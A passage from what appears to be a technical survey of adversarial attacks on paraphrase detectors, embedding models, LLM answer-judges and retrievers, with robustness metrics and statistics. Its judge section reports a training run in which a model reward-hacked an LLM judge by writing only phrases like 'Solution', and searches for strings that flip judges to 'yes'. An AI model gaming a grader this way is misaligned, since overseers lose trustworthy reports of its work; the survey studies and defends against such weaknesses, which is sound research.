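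To create a non-paraphrase pair, Shi and Huang took one sentence from each of two different pairs, and their attack inserted the same words into both. For example, it added "credit score" to a question about recovering a Gmail account and to one about school management software, and BERT then classified the two questions as paraphrases. These questions share only a few words, unlike PAWS pairs, which share nearly all of them, so the error shows that even modest overlap can mislead a model.

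The replacement words come from a masked language model, which is trained to fill in blanks. The attack blanks out one position in each sentence and scores every possible word w by

P(w | rest of first sentence) × P(w | rest of second sentence)

A word has to fit both sentences to score well. The attack keeps the top 25 candidates for each pair of positions.

It then uses beam search, which follows several partial solutions at once. In each round, it first tries blanking out different positions and keeps the 25 versions that lower the correct answer's score most. It fills the blanks with the candidate words, producing up to 625 versions, and again keeps the best 25. The attack stops when the model errs or after five rounds. For MRPC, whose sentences are longer, Shi and Huang doubled all three limits, allowing up to 2,500 versions per round and ten rounds. Attacking an MRPC pair took roughly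 eight to ten times as long as attacking a QQP pair.

The tests used three models and 1,000 pairs from each dataset, half of them paraphrases. Two of the models were BiMPM, a recurrent network, and DIIN, the word-comparison network from the PAWS tests.

| Dataset | Model | Full test set | Sampled pairs before attack | After attack | After attack, with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
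| QQP | BiMPM | 88.1 | 93.7 | 11.1 | 21.4 |
| QQP | DIIN | 88.7 | 94.6 | 19.6 | 53.6 |
| QQP | BERT | 91.0 | 94.3 | 24.1 | 66.0 |
| MRPC | BiMPM | 73.4 | 92.3 | 1.7 | 36.9 |
| MRPC | DIIN | 76.3 | 95.2 | 24.3 | 63.7 |
| MRPC | BERT | 84.2 | 97.0 | 23.8 | 87.0 |

Under attack, BERT's accuracy fell from 94.3% to 24.1% on QQP and from 97.0% to 23.8% on MRPC. A program that always answers "paraphrase" would stay at 50% accuracy, because no edit can change its answer. After-attack accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without accuracy on ordinary pairs.

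The starting scores are higher than on the full test sets because the non-paraphrases were obviously unrelated. Before the attack, BERT classified all of these unrelated pairs correctly on MRPC, but only 66.4% of the real non-paraphrases in the MRPC test set, which describe similar events. After the attack, its accuracy on the unrelated pairs was 14.8% on QQP and 2.0% on MRPC. Its accuracy on the paraphrases was higher, at 33.4% on QQP and 45.6% on MRPC.

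Some of the attacked texts are also nonsense. One QQP example is a question about what "global interactions" a visitor should bring to someone's plane. People can still tell that this question differs from one about the expansion of the universe, but no real user would ask it. Crowd workers rated the grammar of the edited QQP pairs at 2.15 on a scale of 1 to 3, compared with 2.48 for the originals.

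### Correcting for wrong labels

Shi and Huang had crowd workers label 100 of BERT's failures on each dataset, which allows a rough correction. On QQP, the workers' majority vote matched the official label for 79% of these failures.

1. Of the 1,000 attacked pairs, BERT got 241 right and 759 wrong.
2. If the sample is representative, about 79% of the 759 failures, or 600, have a correct label.
3. Discarding the other 159 leaves 841 pairs. BERT got 241 of them right, which is 28.7%.

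The corrected accuracy is therefore about 29% instead of 24.1%. With only 100 labeled failures, the margin of error on the 79% is about eight points either way, so the corrected figure is between 27% and 31%. On MRPC, the workers agreed with 88% of the labels, and the same calculation raises BERT's accuracy from 23.8% to 26.2%. Wrong labels explain only a small part of either drop.

The correction has two weaknesses. The workers checked only BERT's failures, so some of its 241 correct answers may also have been scored against wrong labels. The search also stopped as soon as BERT disagreed with the official label. If it had rejected the invalid edits and continued, it might have found valid edits that fooled BERT, so a stricter attack might not produce the same 29%.

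The edits don't cause all of the disagreement, since the workers matched only 92% of the labels on unedited QQP pairs. In one attacked pair, the questions are how to "buy anything" at age 55 and how to "buy anything" fast. The original questions were about losing weight at 55 and losing weight fast. The official label is "paraphrase", but many people would call even the original questions different.

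### What adversarial training fixed

Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial inputs with their correct labels. Shi and Huang ran a version of their attack that needed less computation against the model as it trained, so that about 10% of each batch consisted of new examples targeting its current weaknesses. This training raised BERT's accuracy under the full attack to 66.0% on QQP and 87.0% on MRPC.

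Jin and colleagues improved robustness much less with a simpler method. They collected the TextFooler examples that had fooled BERT, added them to the training data once and trained a new model. Accuracy under attack on SNLI rose only from 4.0% for the original model to 8.3% for the new one. Generating new examples during training probably contributed to Shi and Huang's larger improvement, although the two studies also used different attacks and tasks.

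On MRPC, the training raised BERT's accuracy on the attacked unrelated pairs from 2.0% to 93.0% but lowered its accuracy on the real non-paraphrases from 66.4% to 55.2%. BERT now rejected more pairs about different subjects that happen to share words, but it also accepted more pairs about similar events that differ in an important detail. Accepting those similar pairs is the more serious error for a duplicate detector, because unrelated questions rarely come close to the threshold. On QQP, the drop was smaller and affected the paraphrases, where accuracy fell from 90.7% to 87.6%.

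Shi and Huang used the same type of attack for training and testing, so their results don't show whether the retrained models would resist a different one.

### Tokens that disturb almost any pair

An attacker can also search a model's vocabulary once for tokens that distort similarity scores, then reuse them on any text. In 2024, people discussing a competition on Kaggle, a data science site, noticed that adding the Romanian word "lucrarea" several times to a sentence could raise its similarity score with an unrelated one. *Sticking to the Mean* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that such "sticky tokens" pull similarity scores towards a value typical of the model.

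They define this value, u, as the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of all the tokens in the model's vocabulary. A token t is sticky if, for any two sentences s₁ and s₂,

|sim(s₁, s₂ with t inserted n times) − u| ≤ ε

This has to hold whether the copies of t are at the start, at the end or in random places. Chen and colleagues used eight copies and set the tolerance ε separately for each model.

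Testing every token on every sentence pair would take too long, so the detector narrows the search. It keeps only sentence pairs whose similarity is below u, and removes tokens that ordinary text can never produce. It then inserts each remaining token into a few sentences, shortlists the 2% that raise similarity most consistently, and checks those against all the kept pairs. This confirms that a token raises low scores, but doesn't test whether it also lowers high ones, because the detector ignores pairs that start above u.

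The detector found 868 sticky tokens in 40 models from 14 families, including Sentence-T5, E5 and several models built from LLMs. About 7% were markers that models use internally, such as the one that ends a text, and 22% contained characters outside the standard English alphabet. Others were ordinary words such as "velvet" and "carpet". The number per model ranged from 2 to 103 and did not depend consistently on model size, but these counts are hard to compare because ε ranged from 0.03 to 0.21.

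The typical value also varies by model, and is about 0.8 for sentence-t5-base but 0.19 for all-mpnet-base-v2. If a system's threshold is 0.75, a sticky token could push an unrelated pair over it with the first model but not the second.

To measure the effect on ordinary tasks, Chen and colleagues added tokens amounting to 10% of each text's length. They compared sticky tokens with randomly chosen ordinary ones. The table shows Spearman correlation on the STS Benchmark and the standard MTEB score on a set of duplicate questions.

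| Model | STS, unchanged | STS, ordinary tokens | STS, sticky tokens | Duplicates, unchanged | Duplicates, ordinary tokens | Duplicates, sticky tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E5-Mistral-7B | 84.6 | 81.3 | 67.5 | 89.9 | 89.1 | 80.6 |
| gte-Qwen2-7B | 81.6 | 72.3 | 66.8 | 93.1 | 93.1 | 86.7 |
| sentence-t5-base | 85.5 | 81.3 | 81.2 | 91.2 | 87.9 | 88.4 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 83.4 | 74.1 | 73.2 | 90.2 | 86.2 | 85.9 |
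| instructor-base | 85.9 | 80.0 | 84.2 | 92.1 | 88.4 | 91.3 |
| Mean of all 11 models | 81.8 | 74.9 | 73.0 | 89.1 | 85.7 | 83.9 |

Most of the average damage came from inserting an irrelevant token, whether or not it was sticky. Ordinary tokens lowered scores on the STS Benchmark by about seven points, and sticky ones lowered them by about two more. On each dataset, ordinary tokens did more harm than sticky ones in four of the 11 models, but sticky tokens did far more harm to E5-Mistral-7B. The largest single effect was on search results. On one collection, sentence-t5-base's score fell from 28.6 to 13.7 with sticky tokens and only to 28.5 with ordinary ones.

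Chen and colleagues suggest removing problematic tokens from the vocabulary but did not test a defense. They also had to leave out commercial models such as OpenAI's, whose vocabularies are hard to obtain.

### LLMs that judge whether answers match

Developers who train LLMs on math and factual questions often use a second LLM to judge whether an answer is equivalent to a reference answer. If the judge wrongly accepts an answer, training rewards the model for a mistake. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a weakness they discovered in such judges by accident. One of their training runs in effect became a search attack on the judge when the model stopped solving problems and wrote only short opening phrases like "Solution", which the judge kept accepting.

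The researchers then gave judges ten empty or generic responses, including a single blank space, on five sets of questions, so every "yes" was a false positive. The table's last column gives each judge's agreement with people on ordinary answers, measured by Cohen's kappa.

| Judge | Average false positive rate | Worst case | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
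| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people almost as well as GPT-4o did, but it accepted empty or generic answers more than four times as often. A smaller Qwen2.5 model agreed with people less but accepted far fewer of these answers. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted them 12.4% of the time on average and 57.7% in the worst case, while OpenAI's o1 accepted them 6.0% of the time on average and 37.3% in the worst case. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

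When the question was left out of the prompt and the judge saw only the two answers, Qwen2.5-72B's false positive rate on grade-school math fell from 87.6% to zero. On a set of general reasoning questions, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. Retraining worked better. Zhao and colleagues made Master-RM-7B by adding 20,000 opening sentences, all labeled as wrong answers, to a judge's training data. None of them was among the ten test responses.

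A judge that passes a test on ten known responses may still be fooled by a new search. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) built a search that finds short, natural-looking strings that turn a judge's "no" into "yes". When they added the strings to a response instead of replacing it, false positive rates reached 58.1% for Omni-Judge, a model specialized in checking math answers, but were at most 23% for judges from the Qwen and Gemma families. They then retrained Omni-Judge on strings the search had found and ran a new search. The 3,954 new strings fooled the retrained judge 12.3% of the time, compared with 10.0% for test strings from the earlier pool, so the defense held up reasonably well against a repeat of the same kind of search.

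Simpler checkers tend to make the opposite mistake, rejecting correct answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports an audit in which four rule-based configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of mathematically identical rewrites of the reference answer. On one set of math problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while an LLM judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

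### Upper and lower bounds on robustness

A successful attack proves more than a failed one. One valid edit that makes the model err settles the matter for that pair, whereas a failed search shows only that the edits it tried did not work. To make this precise, a tester first has to state a set of allowed edits. Worst-case accuracy is then the share of pairs that the model gets right under every edit in the set. Provided that the labels are correct,

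certified accuracy ≤ worst-case accuracy ≤ after-attack accuracy

A longer or better search can only lower the upper bound. In Shi and Huang's QQP test, about 600 of the 1,000 pairs had a valid edit that fooled BERT, so its worst-case accuracy on the 1,000 pairs was at most about 40%. This bound is higher than the corrected 29% because BERT might still withstand every valid edit to a pair whose edit was invalid, so the bound can't count that pair as an error.

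Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, work out what a tester can conclude from a failed search. If an attack fails on all 100 randomly chosen texts, the tester can be 95% confident that the same attack would succeed on fewer than 3% of similar texts, since 1 − 0.05^(1/100) is 0.0295. This bound does not apply to other attacks.

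A failed search is stronger evidence of robustness if every allowed edit lies close to one that the search tried. In a simplified model where small edits move an embedding in proportion to their size, a failed search with gaps of up to a tenth of the permitted distance would still guarantee safety for edits up to 80% of that distance. But the number of candidates needed grows exponentially with the number of independent ways to reword the text. The distance is measured with another embedding model, so an edit within the limit could still change the meaning.

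Certified accuracy is the share of pairs for which a tester can prove that no allowed edit causes an error. For a small set of edits, the tester can check every case. If a sentence has six replaceable words with five options each, there are 15,625 versions, and a computer can test them all. Twelve words with ten options each give a trillion versions, so the tester has to prove a limit on the effect of all the edits at once. If a tester could prove that no allowed edit to one text turns its embedding by more than 5 degrees, then with a cosine threshold of 0.85, or 31.8 degrees, every pair that scores above about 0.89 would be certain to stay "equivalent". Proving the 5-degree limit is hard, and a cautious proof will leave out many pairs that are safe.

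A certificate covers only the stated edits, so one for synonyms does not cover typos. For a paraphrase model, the set of edits must also exclude those that change the meaning. If the set included inserting "not" into one sentence of a paraphrase pair, a certificate that the model's answer never changes would prove that the model ignores negation.

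## Which metrics reveal the failures

After an attack, a tester has counts of right and wrong answers and must decide which ratios to report. Kumar and Mishra (2025), in *Robustness in Large Language Models*, note that the field has no unified robustness metrics. Even the most common metric, the attack success rate, has more than one definition.

### Success rates and after-attack accuracy

Suppose a test set has N pairs, a model gets C of them right, and an attack flips F of those answers to wrong ones. People then check the altered pairs and find that V of the F flips are valid, meaning the official label is still correct. The last column of the table uses N = 100, C = 90, F = 45 and V = 9.

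| Metric | Ratio | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before the attack | C / N | 90% |
| Attack success rate | F / C | 50% |
| Validated attack success rate | V / C | 10% |
| After-attack accuracy | (C − F) / N | 45% |
| Validated after-attack accuracy | (C − V) / N | 81% |

The success rate is the share of a model's correct predictions that the attack turns wrong, while after-attack accuracy is the share of all pairs the model still gets right. If one model gets 90 of 100 pairs right and the attack turns 36 of those wrong, and another gets 60 right and the attack turns 6 wrong, both end at 54% accuracy. The success rates are 40% and 10%. The second model resists the attack much better, but it is no more accurate under attack because it was less accurate to begin with.

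Some papers use a different denominator. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) divides the number of misclassified altered texts by the number of all altered texts. In the example, this method would give 55% if the tester also altered the ten pairs the model already got wrong and they stayed wrong.

The 81% is an upper limit because it counts all 36 invalid flips as correct answers, and a longer search might have found a valid edit that fooled the model on some of those pairs. Another option is to discard the 36 pairs, which gives an accuracy of 45/64, or 70%, and a success rate of 9/54, or 17%. The corrected figure of 29% for BERT under Shi and Huang's attack also excludes invalid flips.

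The validity check has to cover the successful edits in particular, because an edit that accidentally changes the meaning is more likely to change a good model's answer. A random sample of all edits will therefore make the successful ones look more valid than they are.

An attack's success rate also depends on how many queries it makes. Under the stricter constraints that Morris and colleagues set, GeneticAttack's search method fooled BERT on 12.0% of Rotten Tomatoes reviews, compared with 10.6% for TextFooler's, but it needed an average of 4,432 queries per review while TextFooler's needed only 27. One constraint had a far larger effect than the choice of search method. When the researchers removed the minimum similarity required between a word and its replacement, TextFooler's success rate rose from 10.6% to 52.9%.

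### Errors in each direction

An attack success rate adds together errors that have different consequences. When a duplicate detector produces a false positive, the site merges two different questions, and one of them may lose its answer. A false negative only leaves a duplicate in place. The tester should report a rate for each:

- False positive rate: pairs wrongly called the same, divided by all pairs with different meanings.
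- False negative rate: pairs wrongly called different, divided by all pairs with the same meaning.

Accuracy combines the false positive and false negative rates in proportions that depend on the test set. A duplicate detector with a false positive rate of 2% and a false negative rate of 10% has an accuracy of 94% on a balanced test set. If only one candidate pair in 100 on a real site is a duplicate, then among 10,000 pairs the detector finds 90 of the 100 duplicates and wrongly accepts 198 of the other 9,900 pairs. Its accuracy rises to 97.9%, yet more than two thirds of the pairs it accepts are not duplicates. An average over several tests, such as the averaged error in PARAPHRASUS, can hide the same kind of imbalance.

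Both rates also depend on the threshold, so a tester needs a metric that doesn't. Suppose an embedding model gives two paraphrase pairs scores of 0.90 and 0.88 and two non-paraphrase pairs 0.82 and 0.80. With a threshold of 0.85, it gets all four right. If typos lower every score by 0.10, the model rejects both paraphrases and its accuracy falls to 50%. The area under the precision-recall curve stays at a perfect 1, because both paraphrases still score higher than the non-paraphrases. The developer could fix the problem by lowering the threshold to 0.75, whereas no threshold would have helped BERT on PAWS.

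This repair only works if all the texts have typos. If clean and misspelled pairs are mixed, the misspelled paraphrases score 0.80 and 0.78 while the clean non-paraphrases score 0.82 and 0.80, so no single threshold separates them. A tester should therefore calculate the area for the clean and altered pairs combined, as well as for each group.

To compare datasets with different shares of paraphrases, a tester can report how often a model scores a randomly chosen paraphrase above a randomly chosen non-paraphrase, because guessing gives 50% on this measure whatever the share of paraphrases.

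### Contrast sets

A program that always answers "yes" gets 50% accuracy on a balanced set of pairs. It scores zero if the tester matches each paraphrase pair with an edited version whose correct answer is "no" and gives credit only for getting both right.

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, propose this kind of scoring for language tests in general. An expert takes an ordinary test item and makes small changes that usually alter the correct answer. The original and its edited versions form a group, and the metric is

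contrast consistency = groups with every answer right / all groups

The experts wrote the edits without looking at any model's answers, which avoids a selection effect like AdvGLUE's. For most datasets, each edit took one to three minutes.

Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten datasets. None of the datasets tests paraphrase identification, but the results show that accuracy and consistency can differ widely.

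| Dataset | Task | Original items | Edited items | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | film review sentiment | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| PERSPECTRUM | does a statement support a claim? | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| BoolQ | yes/no questions about a passage | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| NLVR2 | is a sentence true of two images? | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |

Researchers who had not written the edits scored only 0.4 points lower on the edited items than on the originals for IMDb, and 1.2 points lower for PERSPECTRUM, so the edited items were not simply harder.

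Consistency scores are hard to compare across datasets because the groups differ in size. IMDb groups have two items, while BoolQ groups average almost six. Guessing between two labels at random gets every item right in 25% of groups of two but only 1.6% of groups of six. Gardner and colleagues also stress that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power". Failing one shows that a model is wrong near that item, but a model that passes may still fail on edits the expert never tried.

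#### Consistency at a given accuracy

A more accurate model will usually be more consistent too, simply because it has more right answers to fill the groups. Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, separate the two effects. With n groups of two and a right answers in total, the number of complete groups c must lie between a − n (or zero, if that is negative) and a/2. If the right answers fell at random, the probability of exactly c complete groups would be

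P(c | a) = (n choose c) × (n − c choose a − 2c) × 2^(a − 2c) / (2n choose a)

The numerator counts the ways to pick the complete groups, then the half-right groups, then which half of each is right. The denominator counts all the ways to place *a* right answers. Relative consistency is the probability that a random placement gives no more complete groups than the model achieved.

In one example with 100 groups, the first model has 65% accuracy and 45% consistency, and the second has 75% accuracy and 55% consistency. The second is the better model to use. But if each model's correct answers were distributed at random, the first would get every answer right in about 42 groups and the second in about 56, so only the first is more consistent than its accuracy predicts. Their relative consistencies are 93.0% and 37.1%, respectively.

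A relative consistency near zero is the most informative result for a similarity model. The program that always answers "yes" gets this result because it ignores the edits. It has 100 right answers but no complete groups, whereas placing those answers at random would complete about 25. Johnson and Marasović found the same pattern in a grammar parser from Gardner and colleagues' tests. The parser had a consistency of 17.3% and a relative consistency of about zero. A reading comprehension model had almost the same consistency, 17.6%, but a relative consistency of 97.8%.

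High values are weaker evidence because the formula assumes that all items are equally difficult, and Johnson and Marasović acknowledge that they aren't. If some groups are easy and others hard, correct answers will cluster in the easy groups even when a model has no special ability to handle the edits.

The Sentence Smith test also uses matched groups, but a model passes if it scores the true paraphrase above the edited sentence. A model that scores them 0.95 and 0.93 passes, even though a system with a threshold of 0.85 would accept both as paraphrases. Contrast consistency, applied to the system's final yes-or-no answers, would count this as a failure.

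### CheckList

A single accuracy or consistency score doesn't show what kind of input causes the errors. CheckList, which Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) present in *Beyond Accuracy*, borrows from software testing and reports a separate failure rate for each behavior. The tester lists abilities that the task requires, such as handling negation, names or the order of events, and writes up to three types of test for each:

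- A minimum functionality test consists of simple examples with known answers, often made from a template.
- An invariance test makes a change that should leave the answer the same, such as a typo. For these, Ribeiro and colleagues count a failure only if the answer changes and the model's probability moves by more than 0.1.
- A directional expectation test makes a change that should push the answer in a known direction, such as replacing a name in only one of two questions.

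*Beyond Accuracy* tested BERT and RoBERTa models that were trained on QQP and had ordinary accuracies of 91.1% and 91.3%. The table gives some of their failure rates, as percentages.

| Test | Type | Expected answer | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "photographer" / "accredited photographer" | functionality | different | 78.4 | 78.0 |
| "more vocal" / "more outspoken" | functionality | same | 22.8 | 39.2 |
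| "more optimistic" / "less pessimistic" | functionality | same | 69.4 | 100.0 |
| "is an advisor" / "used to be an advisor" | functionality | different | 61.8 | 96.8 |
| "eat before 10pm" / "eat after 10pm" | functionality | different | 98.0 | 34.4 |
| "not biased" / "biased" | functionality | different | 18.6 | 0.0 |
| Active to passive, same meaning | functionality | same | 65.8 | 98.6 |
| Active to passive, roles reversed | functionality | different | 97.4 | 100.0 |
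| One typo | invariance | unchanged | 18.2 | 12.0 |
| Order of the two questions swapped | invariance | unchanged | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| Question paired with its own paraphrase | directional | same | 69.0 | 25.0 |
| Name changed in one question | directional | different | 35.1 | 30.1 |

BERT and RoBERTa are almost equally accurate on QQP but fail on different inputs. BERT misses most of the paraphrases, and RoBERTa misses a quarter. RoBERTa nearly always treats a current advisor and a former one as the same, while BERT does so less often.

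Within each functionality test in the table, every item has the same correct answer, so the rates have to be read together. A program that always answers "different" would match RoBERTa's perfect result on "not biased". The two active-passive tests are more revealing as a pair, because RoBERTa gets nearly every item in both backwards. Comparing the order of the names would produce this result, but RoBERTa doesn't do that consistently, since it also accepts "Is Sean hurting Ethan?" and "Is Ethan hurting Sean?" as duplicates.

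Invariance tests are easy to create because they need no labels, but a program that always gives the same answer passes all of them. Still, if swapping the two questions changes a model's answer, at least one of the answers must be wrong. An embedding model scored by cosine similarity can't fail this swap test, since cos(u, v) equals cos(v, u).

These rates depend on which behaviors the testers thought of and how they wrote the templates, so they don't estimate how often a model errs on a real site. Ribeiro and colleagues gave 18 people two hours to test the BERT model. Those who worked without guidance wrote an average of 5.8 tests and found 2.2 bugs that they considered worth fixing, while those given a list of abilities and the template tool averaged 13.5 tests and 6.2 such bugs.

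### SAGE

Goel, Lee and Ramchandran (2025), in *SAGE*, combine five categories of test into one benchmark for similarity scores:

- Clustering: whether documents on the same topic group together, on 11 MTEB datasets.
- Human preference: whether the similarity between a text and its summary agrees with people's ratings of summaries and their choices between them.
- Robustness: whether harmless changes lower similarity less than harmful ones.
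- Sensitivity: whether similarity falls by the expected amount when text is missing or filler is present.
- Retrieval: how much search quality remains after altered copies of the documents join the collection.

The tests covered five commercial embedding models and four older formulas. BM25 and ROUGE score texts by their matching words. Jaccard similarity divides the number of distinct tokens that two texts share by the number that appear in either, and the Levenshtein ratio measures edit distance in characters. All scores run from 0 to 1, and the overall score is their unweighted average.

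| Model or formula | Overall | Clustering | Human preference | Robustness | Sensitivity | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-embedding-3-large (OpenAI) | 0.524 | 0.443 | 0.682 | 0.243 | 0.794 | 0.457 |
| gemini-embedding-001 (Google) | 0.504 | 0.387 | 0.674 | 0.319 | 0.725 | 0.417 |
| voyage-3-large (Voyage) | 0.492 | 0.397 | 0.668 | 0.229 | 0.757 | 0.411 |
| text-embedding-3-small (OpenAI) | 0.474 | 0.483 | 0.654 | 0.011 | 0.794 | 0.426 |
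| embed-v4.0 (Cohere) | 0.458 | 0.396 | 0.648 | 0.070 | 0.789 | 0.389 |
| Jaccard similarity | 0.423 | 0.191 | 0.577 | 0.163 | 0.905 | 0.280 |
| Levenshtein ratio | 0.404 | 0.140 | 0.532 | 0.333 | 0.857 | 0.160 |
| ROUGE | 0.402 | 0.190 | 0.568 | 0.178 | 0.875 | 0.200 |
| BM25 | 0.399 | 0.209 | 0.591 | 0.283 | 0.673 | 0.240 |

The robustness scores are the most striking. Text-embedding-3-small ranks first on clustering but scores only 0.011 on robustness, and even the most robust embedding model scores 0.319, below the 0.333 of simple edit distance. Goel and colleagues conclude that leading models are not ready for noisy text. How far the scores support this conclusion depends on what the robustness test requires.

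#### The required order

The robustness test uses biomedical papers, bills and news articles, each with a summary, and compares each original with altered copies. Three alterations keep the meaning: capitalizing random letters, deleting every tenth character, and replacing some vowels with digits. Three others are meant to change it: shuffling the sentences, shuffling the words, and toggling negation. A good metric should rate the meaning-preserving copies as most similar to the original, followed by the summary and then the meaning-changing copies.

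The middle of this order is questionable. The biomedical papers average 4,227 words and their summaries 277. A copy of a paper with a single "not" added or its sentences rearranged still contains thousands of words of detail that the summary leaves out, so a reasonable reader could call the copy more similar to the original than the summary is. The required order makes sense for a system that checks whether claims are accurate, but less so for one that looks for related documents.

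The meaning of 0.333 is also unclear. According to the main text, the score is the share of documents for which the whole order holds. According to the appendix, it is the average of three separate conditions:

1. The meaning-preserving copies all score above the summary.
2. The summary scores above all the meaning-changing copies.
3. The meaning-preserving copies all score above all the meaning-changing ones.

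The results for edit distance fit the appendix better. A copy with typos shares far more characters with the original than a short summary does, so condition 1 should nearly always hold. Toggling a negation changes only a few characters, so conditions 2 and 3 should nearly always fail. That would give a score of about one third on every collection, and the actual scores were 0.335, 0.333 and 0.331. On this reading, edit distance meets one condition on almost every document and almost never gets the whole order right, rather than succeeding on a third of the documents.

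The chance level also depends on the reading. If all the similarities were random, the three conditions would hold 25%, 25% and 5% of the time, for an average of 0.18, while the whole order would hold for one document in 140, or 0.007. Text-embedding-3-small's score of 0.011 is therefore either far below chance or about equal to it. If it is far below, the model consistently scores the summary above at least one of the corrupted copies, which is a weakness for anyone who has to search badly scanned text. A reader who ranked the paper with one "not" above its summary, but otherwise agreed with the required order, would score 0.667 under the appendix's rule and zero under the main text's.

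#### Sensitivity and retrieval

Jaccard similarity's lead on sensitivity comes from the scoring formula. If the tester inserts or removes a proportion p of the text, Goel and colleagues expect the similarity to be

1 − p / (1 + p) = 1 / (1 + p)

and they subtract the average error from 1. When a document has n distinct tokens and the filler adds pn new ones, Jaccard similarity is n / (n + pn), which is exactly the expected value. It averaged 0.960 on insertions. On removals, where the formulas differ, it averaged 0.850, slightly below the 0.866 of Cohere's embedding model. Nothing about meaning requires cosine similarity to follow this curve, so the test is better evidence about calibration to one formula than about understanding.

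For retrieval, Goel and colleagues add 18 altered versions of every document to BEIR's search collections. They divide the NDCG@10 on the altered collection by the original NDCG@10, then take the harmonic mean of these ratios, which gives extra weight to the lowest ones. text-embedding-3-large scored highest, at 0.457.

The result looks like a loss of more than half the search quality, but the paper doesn't specify whether an altered copy of a relevant document counts as relevant. If it doesn't, a harmless copy can lower the score a lot. For example, when a copy with random capitals ranks first and pushes the only relevant document to second, NDCG@10 falls from 1 to 0.63, although the user finds the same information. Copies with shuffled words or missing passages are a more serious problem, and a separate score for each type of change would distinguish them from harmless copies.

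### Sampling error and repeated runs

For an accuracy p measured on n independent pairs, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

This formula gives the margin of nearly five points on AdvGLUE's 422 QQP pairs. Halving that margin would take four times as many pairs, and the margin on the 65 template pairs alone is about 12 points. Validated success rates are often based on small samples too. The 10% in the worked example comes from nine valid flips among 90 pairs, so its margin is about six points.

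The formula assumes the pairs are independent, but adversarial test sets often break this assumption. Two hundred questions from one CheckList template may all fail for the same reason, and several edits of one sentence share most of their words. A tester can account for this by resampling whole templates or source sentences instead of single pairs.

When two models answer the same pairs, the tester should compare them pair by pair, because the two accuracies alone don't show how likely the gap is to arise by chance. McNemar's test uses only the pairs on which exactly one model is right. Suppose model A beats model B by ten pairs out of 422, or 2.4 points. If they differ on 60 pairs, with A right on 35 and B on 25, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. If they differ on only 12, with A right on 11 and B on one, it would arise less than 1% of the time.

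A model's answers can also vary with the random seed used to train it. Morris and colleagues added TextFooler's examples to BERT's training data for Rotten Tomatoes and averaged the results over five seeds. They found no significant change in robustness, contrary to what Jin and colleagues had reported for adversarial training.

Results also vary between runs in tests that generate new text. Over six runs by Frank and Afli on a biomedical dataset, all-mpnet-base-v2 lost an average of 3.2 points, with a standard deviation of 2.2, so a single run could easily have shown a loss of one point or of five. Averaging the six runs reduces the standard error to 0.9. That error reflects only the randomness of the paraphraser, not the choice of sentence pairs.

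Frank and Afli compared four models with all-mpnet-base-v2 using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. The test takes the difference between two models' scores on each dataset, ranks the differences by size and checks whether the positive or negative ones dominate. They also applied Holm's correction, which sets a stricter standard when a study makes several comparisons. Three models were significantly better than all-mpnet-base-v2 and EmbeddingGemma was worse, with p-values of at most 0.00000014.

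Those p-values are too small because the test treated nine datasets with six runs each as 54 separate results. Six paraphrases of the same dataset mostly repeat the same evidence. Frank and Afli also report a more cautious analysis that averages the runs first. That leaves nine values, one per dataset, so the smallest p-value the test can produce is 0.004. Applying the test to their published averages gives corrected p-values between about 0.016 and 0.039, so all four differences remain significant at the 5% level, but by a much smaller margin.

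## Retrieval under altered queries and planted documents

A search system ranks a whole collection of documents by their similarity to a query, so a tester can alter either the query or the collection. In a query-variation test, the tester adds typos, rewords the query, negates it or adds an instruction, and the documents that answer it should still rank first. In a planted-document test, the tester adds or edits documents to make them rank higher than they should. The two tests need different metrics because typos usually make the results somewhat worse for many queries, whereas a planted document can dominate the results for a few queries and leave the rest unchanged.

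### Typos and rewording

*On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* applied both tests to eight embedding models. Contriever and BGE-M3 are small models with a BERT-like architecture. The other six are built from LLMs and have 4 to 8 billion parameters. Of these, Qwen3, Linq and GTE are general-purpose models, and ReasonIR, DIVER and ReasonEmbed were trained for queries that require reasoning.

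A program varied each query in five ways:

| Variation | What the program does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | makes one typo in a longer word | "party" becomes "paryt" |
| Reordering | swaps two words | "who plays the doc in back to the future" becomes "who back the doc in plays to the future" |
| Synonym | replaces one word | "come out" becomes "arriving out" |
| Paraphrase | rewrites the query by back-translation or with a paraphrasing model | "why does king from tekken wear a mask" becomes "Why the King of Tekken Wears a Mask" |
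| Keywords | deletes common words such as "the" | "where does the donkey talk in the bible" becomes "donkey talk bible" |

The researchers then measured the fall in NDCG@10 as a share of the original score:

drop rate = (original score − score with varied queries) / original score × 100%

A fall from 0.50 to 0.40 is a drop of 20%. They used four datasets and repeated each test with five random seeds.

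On MS MARCO, a dataset of short web searches, one typo per query lowered Contriever's score by about 42% and BGE-M3's by about 17%. The general-purpose LLM-based models lost only 6% to 12%, but DIVER and ReasonEmbed lost about 27%. These losses were hard to predict from scores on the original queries. Contriever scored 40.7 and Qwen3 43.7 on those queries, but typos widened the gap from three points to roughly 15 or more.

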